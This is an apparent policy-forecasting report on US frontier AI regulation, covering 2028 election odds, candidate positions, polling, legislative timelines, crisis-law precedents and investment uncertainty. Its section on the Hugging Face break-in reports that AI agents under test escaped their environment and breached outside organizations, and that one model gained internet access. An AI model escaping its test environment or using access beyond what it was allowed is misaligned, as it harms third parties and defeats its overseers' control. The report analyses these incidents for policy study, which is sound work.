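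Those numbers should change early in 2027. The Super Intelligence Force is due to deliver its recommendations by about February 1. If Trump's own appointees call for mandatory duties, that would raise the chance that he signs a bill more than any House vote could. It also matters whether Obernolte stays on the rewritten FRONTIER Act. If he does, its supporters can still look for the other Republicans they need. Otherwise, Democrats will probably be writing a bill for the 2028 campaign.

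## What could the 2028 election change, and how soon?

The 2028 election could replace a president who opposes limits on frontier AI with one who campaigned for them. Democrats have perhaps a 60% to 70% chance of winning the White House. But a new statute is unlikely to restrain a training run before late 2030, and at an ordinary pace it would not do so until 2032. Most of the likely candidates want audits, kill switches or a new agency, and few have backed anything that would stop a company from training a model.

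### The odds for each party

Trump cannot run again, so 2028 will be an open election, with no sitting president on the ballot. In the eight open elections since 1950 (1952, 1960, 1968, 1988, 2000, 2008, 2016 and 2024), the president's party won only in 1988, when George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan.

Eight elections are too few to prove much, but the record does suggest that the president's party is at a disadvantage. If it had an even chance in each election, the probability of its winning at most one of the eight would be about 3.5%. If its true chance were 40%, that probability would be about 11%. Several of the elections were also nearly tied. The president's party won the popular vote in 2000 and 2016, and lost it by less than one percentage point in 1960 and 1968. Starting the count in 1876 adds seven open elections, of which the president's party won four, raising its record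 to five out of 15.

The Democrats' landslide in the 2026 midterms adds little to the disadvantage the president's party usually faces in an open election. Republicans made huge gains in 1994 and 2010, yet Bill Clinton and Barack Obama won reelection two years later. Democrats took the House in 2006 and 2018 and then won the presidency, but of these four presidential elections, only 2008 was open. The opposition won all four open elections that followed a midterm in which it gained at least 25 House seats (1952, 1960, 1968 and 2008), but it also won three of the other four.

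Days after the midterms, 52% of Americans expected a Democrat to win in 2028 and 28% expected a Republican, according to a Politico survey reported in La Opinión's *Mayoría de estadounidenses cree que un demócrata ganará la presidencia en 2028* (2026). The survey measures expectations just after a landslide, not how people will vote. Giving the Democrat a 60% to 70% chance of winning puts some weight on the historical record without relying on it too heavily.

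### Two years to legislate

Every president who has taken office since 1993, counting Trump twice, started with his party in control of both chambers of Congress. Five of the six lost at least one chamber at the first midterm. The exception was George W. Bush, who lost the Senate in June 2001, when a Republican senator left the party, and won it back in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Starting with control of both chambers is a recent pattern, as Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush all began under divided government.

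A Democrat elected in 2028 would probably have unified government too. Democrats could lose 42 House seats and six Senate seats that year and still control both chambers, with the vice president breaking ties in the Senate. They would still need 60 Senate votes to pass most bills, so they would have to win four more seats, find Republican votes or abolish the filibuster. If the usual pattern holds, their unified control would last until January 2031.

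### Where the candidates stand

*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 several Democratic contenders were avoiding the question of whether to support Bernie Sanders's proposed pause. That changed on September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation, according to the political newsletter The Big Picture (2026).

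More proposals followed over the next ten days. Curi (2026) reported that Kamala Harris had called for slowing advanced AI, in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*. Boston 25 News described proposals from Jon Ossoff and Josh Shapiro in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*.

Republicans are divided on AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, calls Vice President JD Vance an accelerationist who distrusts Silicon Valley. Some of his likely rivals have become critics of the technology industry, according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*.

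| Possible candidate | Position on AI | Would it restrict training? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ro Khanna (D) | Co-sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; wants criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Yes, under the bill | The Big Picture |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Co-sponsors the same bill; wants strict standards for building and deploying AI | Yes, under the bill | The Big Picture |
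| Kamala Harris (D) | Slow down advanced AI development | Depends on the method | Curi |
| Pete Buttigieg (D) | A kill switch, and regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation | Depends on which industry is the model | The Big Picture |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | Send inspectors into laboratories; seek an AI treaty | Depends on the inspectors' powers and the treaty | Boston 25 News |
| Josh Shapiro (D) | Federal rules requiring independent oversight and transparency | Not directly | Boston 25 News |
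| Gavin Newsom (D) | Signed California laws on independent evaluators; ordered work on kill switches | No | Curi |
| JB Pritzker (D) | Illinois requires yearly outside reports on whether developers follow their own safety plans | No | Curi |
| Mark Kelly (D) | A fund to help workers whose jobs AI threatens | No | The Big Picture |
| JD Vance (R) | Opposes heavy regulation | No | Stokel-Walker |
| Ted Cruz (R) | "Substantially more regulation" | Too vague to tell | The American Conservative |
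| Ron DeSantis (R) | Florida limits on data centers; privacy and consumer protections | Not directly | The American Conservative |

Of these twelve, only Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez have sponsored a bill that would halt training. Sponsoring a bill that cannot pass carries little political risk, so it is weaker evidence of what they would do as president than a detailed plan would be. Ocasio-Cortez has also told supporters that "tech oligarchs" are a bigger threat to humanity than AI robots, which suggests she might focus on curbing corporate power instead of limiting compute.

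Khanna and Buttigieg both cite nuclear power and aviation as models, but the two industries are regulated at different stages. A company needs a federal permit before building a nuclear reactor. An aircraft maker can build prototypes, and fly them with experimental permission, long before regulators certify the design for passengers. An AI agency that copied nuclear regulation would control training, while one that copied aviation would mostly control release. Khanna's call for penalties on releasing uncertified models is closer to aviation.

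The state measures would probably delay training least. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California bills that Newsom signed in September, and leading labs were already working toward the kind of kill switch he wants. Newsom has asked Washington to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. A president who did only that would mainly add audits and paperwork.

Polls cannot yet show which of these positions will prevail. Morris (2026), in *Which 2028 Democrat can unite the party?*, says it is too early for any primary poll to predict the result. Harris does better when pollsters read out a list of names, but when they asked Democrats to name a candidate unprompted, Ocasio-Cortez, Buttigieg and Newsom came up as often as she did.

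### What voters want

Transformer's series on the 2028 election includes a late-2026 poll with the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown." The headline doesn't give a percentage or define "slowdown," which voters could take to mean anything from fewer data centers to a ban on training. Polls with published figures show widespread unease about AI but less agreement about what to do.

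In a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The center's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In another poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026).

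Majorities in both parties say the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. But the parties disagree about working with other countries, which matters for any candidate who proposes a treaty. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

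The most relevant finding is support for a permit system, but it is old, from January 2025. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, asked 1,228 people about several approaches, and Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported the results. Some 73% backed mandatory safety measures combined with approval from a government board before a model's deployment, with 74% support in both parties. The descriptions respondents chose among gave no costs, and the approval covered deployment, not training. Asked to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation at all, 48% preferred the ban and 18% no regulation.

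Public support turns into law only if voters care enough to punish politicians who ignore them. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important that 2028 candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs. But people readily call almost any issue important in polls.

Evidence from the midterms is mixed. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that candidates who promised AI rules won, and notes that voters chose limits in all but one of more than 40 local measures on data centers. But a Reuters newsletter, published in French by Boursorama as *L'audition de Jensen Huang donne un premier aperçu d'un enjeu pour 2028*, concludes that AI was not a decisive issue in November, although anger over data centers and electricity costs showed that it could become one. The local votes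 support that reading because they were about buildings, water and power bills. A president could respond to that anger by restricting data centers without changing training rules.

### The earliest date a new limit could bind

The fastest way to get a stringent rule would be for the current Congress to give the commerce secretary an emergency power to halt a dangerous model. A new president could then use that power almost at once. Since 2009, each new administration's first commerce secretary has taken office in February or March. Trahan writes that her revised FRONTIER Act would include such a power, and that the next president "will inherit whatever foundation Congress builds." Without such a law, a president could issue an export directive or an emergency order within days, but neither clearly covers training by Americans in the United States.

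A new statute would take longer, and the record gives three possible speeds.

1. *A bill that is ready before the inauguration.* George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992. Bill Clinton signed one on February 5, 1993, 16 days after taking office. If Trump vetoes a strict AI bill in 2027 or 2028, Democrats could bring it back in the same way.
2. *A first-year priority.* Trump signed his main tax law in December 2017, 11 months into his term.
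3. *An ordinary pace for a disputed law.* Obama signed the Affordable Care Act 14 months into his term, with large majorities behind him.

A limit that needed detailed rules could not take effect until an agency wrote them. Congress can shorten this step by letting an agency issue rules first and take comments later. In October 2006, it ordered the Department of Homeland Security to write interim security rules for chemical plants within six months, and they took effect the following June. The slowest column below instead assumes that the agency follows the normal procedure quickly, finishing in 22 months. The last two columns assume that a court suspends the rule as soon as it takes effect and then lets it proceed.

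| Step | Bill ready in advance | First-year priority | Ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inauguration | January 2029 | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| President signs the statute | February 2029 | December 2029 | March 2030 |
| Agency's rule takes effect | October 2029 | August 2030 | January 2032 |
| Court suspension | None | Three months | Six months |
| Limit binds | October 2029 | November 2030 | July 2032 |

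October 2029 is possible but would need everything to go right. Family leave already had substantial Republican support when Clinton took office, and it did not require a new office to examine anything, whereas a permit system for training would need staff who could judge applications. Homeland Security had its chemical rules in force within eight months but took years to approve most plants' security plans. November 2030 is therefore a more realistic earliest date, and that is the month of the midterms, when the president's party usually loses seats.

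At the ordinary pace, the limit would take effect only six months before the next inauguration, in January 2033. An opponent who won the 2032 election could stop enforcing it almost as soon as it began to work. Companies could also bring forward their largest training runs after the law was signed but before it took effect, so a limit that exempted runs already under way might speed up training before slowing it down.

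These steps allow a rough estimate of the chance that a new president's stringent rule on frontier AI binds a developer by the end of 2030. The probabilities are judgments and exclude the effect of a major AI accident.

- A Democrat wins with a probability of about 65%, and the party then holds both chambers with a probability of about 85%. Together, that makes 55%.
- The chance that this government passes a law limiting training before January 2031 is perhaps 15% to 30%. Most of the contenders have not asked for one, and it would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate.
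- Between a third and a half of such laws would bind by the end of 2030, which gives 3% to 8% for a new statute.
- The current Congress has a 10% to 25% chance of creating an emergency power. If a Democrat inherits it, the chance that the new administration uses it on a training run or internal model in its first two years might be 15% to 30%. Multiplying by the 65% chance of a Democratic president adds 1% to 5%.

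The total is about 4% to 13%. The middle term is low because few candidates have campaigned on a specific limit on training, so a forecaster should raise the total if the Democratic nominee does.

### If the next president keeps the light approach

Vance is the clearest example of a candidate who would continue Trump's policy. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that in September he rejected calls to slow AI development and described the companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse." He worries that heavy rules would help China and protect the biggest companies from smaller competitors. In a December 1 speech covered in The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he predicted that superintelligence "will be just fine" if people stay in control of it. He asked Congress for laws to protect free speech,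 but these would not affect AI training.

Such a president could do little to speed up training by deregulating, because no federal rule currently slows it. He would matter more if Congress passed a frontier AI law before he took office. He probably could not repeal it, because Republicans would need to gain 43 House seats, assuming they win the December runoffs, and no party has gained that many in a presidential election year since 1948. But his administration could decline to use the law's emergency power or enforce its permit requirements. A Democratic House would also make it hard for him to get a federal law overriding state AI rules.

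Vance might change this position before 2029. In the same week, he warned that robots could turn Americans into wage slaves, according to Boursorama. It notes that he has to balance the Silicon Valley investors who backed his career against the working-class voters he hopes to inherit from Trump. A rival could also win the nomination. Nearly three in ten Trump voters want a nominee who has not worked in Trump's administration, but 82% of the most loyal members of his movement back one who has, La Opinión reports.

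A Republican president who wanted limits might find them easier to pass than a Democrat would. He could bring along some Republican senators, and a Democratic House would supply most of the other votes. Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 after a Democratic Congress passed it with overwhelming support from both parties. Neither Cruz nor DeSantis has proposed anything comparable for AI training. Cruz told CNN that the September warnings were "scary as hell," but he had earlier supported a federal ban on state AI laws. DeSantis has concentrated on privacy, consumers and data centers.

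## Could an AI incident bring strict rules without an election?

An AI incident could lead to a strict rule on frontier AI in any year, whoever holds office, but the annual chance is only about 1% to 4%. Crises have produced federal laws within weeks, and some of those laws have lasted for decades, but most disasters change no law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. By early December Congress had passed no law limiting frontier developers, and every pause in training that year had been voluntary.

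### How an event becomes a law

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden shock that pushes a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon, who coined the term, argued that major policy changes happen when three things come together: a problem that people notice, a solution that somebody has already worked out, and a political mood that favors action. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event matters until its effects appear. He has measured those effects over the following two years.

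Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy often changes in bursts. A small circle of officials, legislators and companies may control policy on a subject for years with little outside interference. When outsiders start paying attention, they are usually critical. Other committees and agencies then claim a role, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. Either a disaster or a slow change in how people see a technology can start this process.

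The main objection to the theory is that most disasters change no law. Birkland accepts this, writing that there is "no guarantee" that an event will produce any change. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries from 2007 to 2011 with the progress each government then reported on disaster policy. About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others, and on some measures they improved less.

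The result applies only loosely to AI, because the governments assessed themselves and a flood has no manufacturer for legislators to regulate. It is still a useful correction to lists of famous crises, since people tend to remember those crises because a law followed.

### Five crises and what Congress did

Each day count below ends with the president's signature. The 1937 count starts when federal officials learned of the deaths, the 1962 count when the Washington Post reported the thalidomide story, and the others on the day of the event or company announcement.

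| Event | Federal law | Days | Who held power | Was a bill ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous medicine, October 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 254 | Democrats | Yes, since 1933 |
| Thalidomide, July 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments | 87 | Democrats | Yes, since 1961 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Emergency planning rules in a nuclear authorization act | 460 | Democrats | Only a routine authorization bill |
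| Enron, December 2001, and WorldCom, June 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 240 from Enron, 35 from WorldCom | Republican president and House, Democratic Senate | Yes |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | None | None | Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | Yes |

In 1937, a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 Americans died. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for four years. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement to the bill that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the company could generally sell the drug.

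The 1962 law matched its crisis even less closely. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices, and opponents had weakened his bill by the time the Post reported how an FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress dropped most of Kefauver's ideas on prices and passed his requirement that companies prove a drug effective. Thalidomide was unsafe rather than ineffective, but the requirement was already drafted. The law also strengthened the FDA's control over experiments on people. Because that control covered drugs still in development, the law is the closest of these precedents to a limit on AI training.

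After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licenses for about 11 months. It needed no new law because reactors already required a license. The House rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits, and the law that Congress eventually passed dealt mainly with emergency plans. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland quotes, judged that the American civilian nuclear industry was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, before the accident that many people blame for its decline. A forecaster who attributed the whole decline to the accident would overestimate what a crisis can do.

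Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditors, is the best precedent for the Congress that meets in January 2027, because it passed under divided government. The House approved a mild bill in April 2002, almost five months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. A stronger bill had just cleared a Senate committee when the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 three weeks later, and George W. Bush, who had favored a milder approach, signed the final version in late July.

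A shocking event and a ready bill are not always enough to change the law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a bill to require them, six short of the 60 votes it needed, and the House never voted. Birkland suggests that when an event makes a problem less ambiguous, defenders of existing policy may resist harder because there is less room for compromise. Congress later passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, 32 days after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

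### The break-in at Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of July, Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

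These incidents only partly meet the conditions that earlier crises suggest. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favors an immediate halt to frontier development, lists what an event needs to change policy: it must be sudden and surprising, people must feel its effects, blame AI and turn against its development, and a policy must be ready. The July break-in clearly met the blame condition, because OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part, but it killed nobody and interrupted no service that most people use.

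The essay shows why that matters by comparing two kinds of cyberattack. The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically sophisticated, but the outages lasted only hours and drew little attention outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did not reach the systems that controlled its pipeline, yet it caused gasoline shortages and panic buying, and the White House stepped in. Within about three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration used an existing power to make pipeline companies report cyberattacks. In March 2022, Congress passed a law extending such reporting requirements to critical infrastructure more widely.

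### What the government did afterward

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Broadband Breakfast reported. In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), Baeza Garcia connects the bill directly to the incident, although the bill would not have covered the break-in. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, but its sponsors had settled on much of their approach before the attack. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

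On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 16 questions about the attack. Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless," and a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the letter and also covers talks among Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan safety bill. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction, so his story may have influenced the senators more than the attack did.

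The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies is weaker evidence that the attack caused federal action. An official confirmed the investigation on September 30, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The White House responded mainly with the voluntary Accord.

By December 4, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier AI. That is not very slow, since neither chamber had passed a bill at the same point after Enron's bankruptcy, and the law after Three Mile Island took more than three times as long. The contrast with WorldCom is a better reason to doubt that strict rules will follow. WorldCom's announcement gave the Senate a second shock just as a strong bill was ready, but a second OpenAI incident in September 2026 and disclosures by other companies had no such effect, perhaps because no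 strict bill was close to a vote.

By December, more bill text was ready. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with a Republican among its sponsors. It would let a federal office limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect after 18 months. If a crisis led Congress to enact it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, and the office might still need time to write its limits.

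### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work more than any federal official had forced a company to. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

| Who imposed it | When | Length | What stopped |
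|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 12 to 30 | 18 days | Foreign nationals' access to two finished Anthropic models |
| OpenAI | August | Two weeks | Training to prepare its latest models for release |
| OpenAI | Until August 28 | Start date unclear | Its largest planned frontier training run |
| Anthropic | Summer | Several weeks | Some higher-risk training and outside hacking tests |
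| OpenAI | Late September to October 1 | 6 to 11 days | Training of its most capable models |

The June directive did not stop any training runs. Even if OpenAI's two-week pause in August and its pause in September had halted all of the company's progress, they would have delayed it by at most 25 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and researchers could do other work.

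Companies also held back releases. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Like federal limits on release, these decisions affect a timeline much less than a halt to training would.

A company can end a voluntary pause when it likes. OpenAI resumed after testing its defenses and fixing the flaws it had found. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, The Straits Times reported.

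*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests why such pauses might be short. The paper models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, with nearly all the rewards going to the winner. Each compares the value of leading with the value of following. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so its cost cancels out of the comparison. A frightening accident may convince developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but it gives neither a reason to let the other win. In the model, an accident changes the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

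The pauses of 2026 don't refute this model, because they were brief and OpenAI also had lawsuits, investigations and its reputation to consider. The company's lobbying fits the model better, because a developer can accept a limit more easily if its rivals have to accept it too. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities."

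### When a crisis would produce strict rules

The past cases suggest that a crisis is most likely to produce a strict federal rule under these conditions:

- *Ordinary people suffer visible harm.* Deaths, blackouts or empty gas stations would put more pressure on Congress than a break-in at a technology company.
- *People can identify the cause.* A pandemic started with AI's help might never meet this condition, because investigators could struggle to prove that the pathogen had been engineered, let alone that AI had helped.
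- *A strict text is ready.* Congress used existing bills in 1938, 1962 and 2002. Much of the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, also came from older proposals, according to Birkland.
- *The issue has not hardened along party lines.* Gun control had by 2012. AI has not yet, although Trump's opposition to limits on American developers could push it that way.
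- *The president would rather sign than resist.* Trump would have to agree, or a crisis would have to move enough Republicans to override his veto.

An agency that already has the power to stop an activity can act much faster than Congress. Regulators could withhold reactor licenses in 1979, but no agency licenses training runs today. Until Congress passes a new law, a president's quickest tool would probably be another export directive like the one in June. But if Congress created an emergency power to halt models in 2027, an incident in 2028 could lead to a binding order within days. The annual chance of a strict response would therefore be higher after such a law passes, even if nobody uses the power at first.

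The estimate of 1% to 4% a year comes from multiplying three judgments:

1. The chance of an AI incident each year that seriously harms the public and that people clearly blame on AI is about 15% to 30%. The incidents of 2026 show that AI systems can escape their developers' control, but the ones described here did not cause that kind of harm. The chance will probably rise as models become more capable.
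2. If such an incident happens, the chance of a new binding federal duty on developers within about a year is 30% to 50%. Four of the five crises above produced a law, but they are famous cases, and the research on natural disasters justifies a large discount.
3. If there is a new duty, the chance that it can delay, cap or forbid training or internal use is about 20% to 25%. Most crisis laws regulate the sale or operation of the product that caused harm, or require reports about it, and the rest of the duties would probably look like that.

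Multiplying the low figures gives 0.9% a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 3.8%. The third figure should be higher for an incident inside a laboratory, like the one in July, than for a cyberattack by criminals using a released model, because the danger would have appeared before the model was sold.

The 2% to 8% estimate for a statute that binds by the end of 2028 already allows for an incident, so simply adding the incident risk to it would double-count. The 4% to 13% estimate for the next president's first two years excludes a major accident. Adding an incident risk of 1% to 4% a year for 2029 and 2030 would raise that estimate by up to about 8 percentage points, though some rules adopted in those years would not bind until later.

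### Whether crisis laws last

Laws passed in a crisis can last long after people forget the event. The 1938 and 1962 drug laws are still the basis of federal drug approval. Sarbanes-Oxley is also still in force, although the Supreme Court struck down part of its design for the board that oversees auditors in 2010. House Republicans tried to abolish the board through budget reconciliation in 2025, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify.

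Opponents may still narrow a crisis law once attention fades. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion, which freed many midsize banks from the stricter supervision. A later Congress could exempt smaller AI developers by raising a compute threshold, although the leading laboratories would probably still be above it. Other crisis laws contain expiry dates, and several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew them.

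A lasting law can also slow a technology for years. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and had other causes, so his figure is probably too high.

These examples are well known partly because they lasted, so they don't justify a lower hazard rate for crisis laws than for other contested statutes. The estimate of about 3% a year for statutes that face strong opposition is a reasonable starting point. Emergency measures by the executive branch tend to end much sooner. The nuclear licensing pause lasted about 11 months and the June directive 18 days, so a modeler might assume that an emergency order against a training run would last between a few weeks and a year.

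## Does the prospect of a policy swing slow investment in AI infrastructure?

The prospect of new rules has slowed investment in AI infrastructure only slightly, if at all. Studies of other industries suggest political uncertainty cuts business investment by about 5% to 9%, but the largest technology companies plan to spend about 85% more in 2026 than in 2025. State pauses on data center construction are a more direct threat. If they last into 2028, the United States might have about 4% less data center capacity at the end of 2029 than it otherwise would, though AI developers could make up some of the shortfall.

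### Why a company might wait

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) explains that when the future is uncertain and a company cannot get its money back, it may gain by putting off a profitable investment until it has more information. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops the idea by treating the chance to invest as an option that a company gives up when it builds. In one of its standard examples, a company should not build until the project is worth twice what it costs.

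Suppose a company can build a data center for $10 billion now, or wait a year to learn whether strict rules are coming. The center will be worth $16 billion under light rules and $6 billion under strict ones, and the two are equally likely. If the company waits and then builds, it loses $2 billion of business in the meantime.

1. If it builds now, the center is worth $11 billion on average, for an expected profit of $1 billion.
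2. If it waits, it builds only under light rules and makes $16 billion − $2 billion − $10 billion = $4 billion. Under strict rules it makes nothing. The expected profit is $2 billion.

The company should wait, even though building now would be profitable. Waiting avoids a $4 billion loss if the rules are strict but costs $2 billion if they are light. If *q* is the probability of strict rules, building now is better when (1 − *q*) × the cost of delay is greater than *q* × the loss under strict rules. The $16 billion does not appear in this comparison. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle," meaning that only the possible bad outcomes give a company a reason to wait. If the company could resell the center for $9 billion under strict rules, it would lose only $1 billion and should build now.

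For AI, *q*, the chance that a federal rule restrains training by the end of 2028, is about 2% to 8%. At 8%, the company in the example should build now if a year's delay would cost it more than about $350 million. It might not learn much by waiting a year, because the next presidential election is two years away.

### How much investment falls before elections

Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, compared companies' investment in election and non-election years in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005. After accounting for growth opportunities and economic conditions, they found that companies invested 4.8% less in election years. Many countries fix their election dates years ahead, so a weak economy cannot have caused those elections.

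Jens (2017) applied a similar approach to elections for U.S. governor in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*. Investment fell by about 5% before these elections, and by up to 15% among the companies most exposed to state politics. This study is the closer precedent for data centers, since governors and state agencies control many of the permits.

Elections are only one source of uncertainty. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) builds an index from the share of articles in ten large American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and policy together. A rise in the index as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 tended to precede a fall of about 6% in total investment. But the index also rises in recessions, when companies would invest less anyway.

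In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) tried to separate the effects of policy uncertainty from those of the wider economy. Because Canada's economy moves closely with the American one, they removed the part of American policy uncertainty that Canadian uncertainty could explain. They also controlled for each company's sales, cash flow and growth prospects. When the policy uncertainty index doubled, the average company's investment rate fell by about 8.7%. The drop was larger among companies whose investments were harder to reverse, as the theory predicts.

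Wind power shows a much larger effect. Since 1992, a federal tax credit has paid wind farms for each unit of electricity they produce in their first ten years, but Congress repeatedly let it expire before renewing it. After lapses at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, new installations fell by 93%, 73% and 77% in the following years. Developers installed about 13 GW in 2012, when the credit was again due to expire, and about 1 GW in 2013, although Congress had renewed it in the first days of January. (A gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

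The effect of policy uncertainty on AI investment is smaller than these swings suggest. The credit was a large part of a wind farm's income, so developers were waiting for the money rather than for information about policy. Much of the 2013 collapse also came from developers rushing to build in 2012. Installations averaged about 7 GW a year over 2012 and 2013, almost the same as in 2011.

### Why companies also rush

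If a rule exempts projects already under way, companies have a reason to start early. Federal law restricted logging where an endangered woodpecker nested, and the bird prefers old pines. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) found that North Carolina landowners near woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, before the birds could move in.

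Competition also weakens the case for waiting. *Option Exercise Games* (2002), by Steven Grenadier, shows that the value of waiting shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows, because a company that waits may lose the market to them. AI executives make a similar argument. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, which implies that building now is better than waiting.

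### AI spending and policy uncertainty

The technology giants plan to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally*. InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026) collected higher forecasts in May, of $800 billion to $900 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Those forecasts predate the midterms, but Revell reported that after the vote analysts still expected strong spending in 2027.

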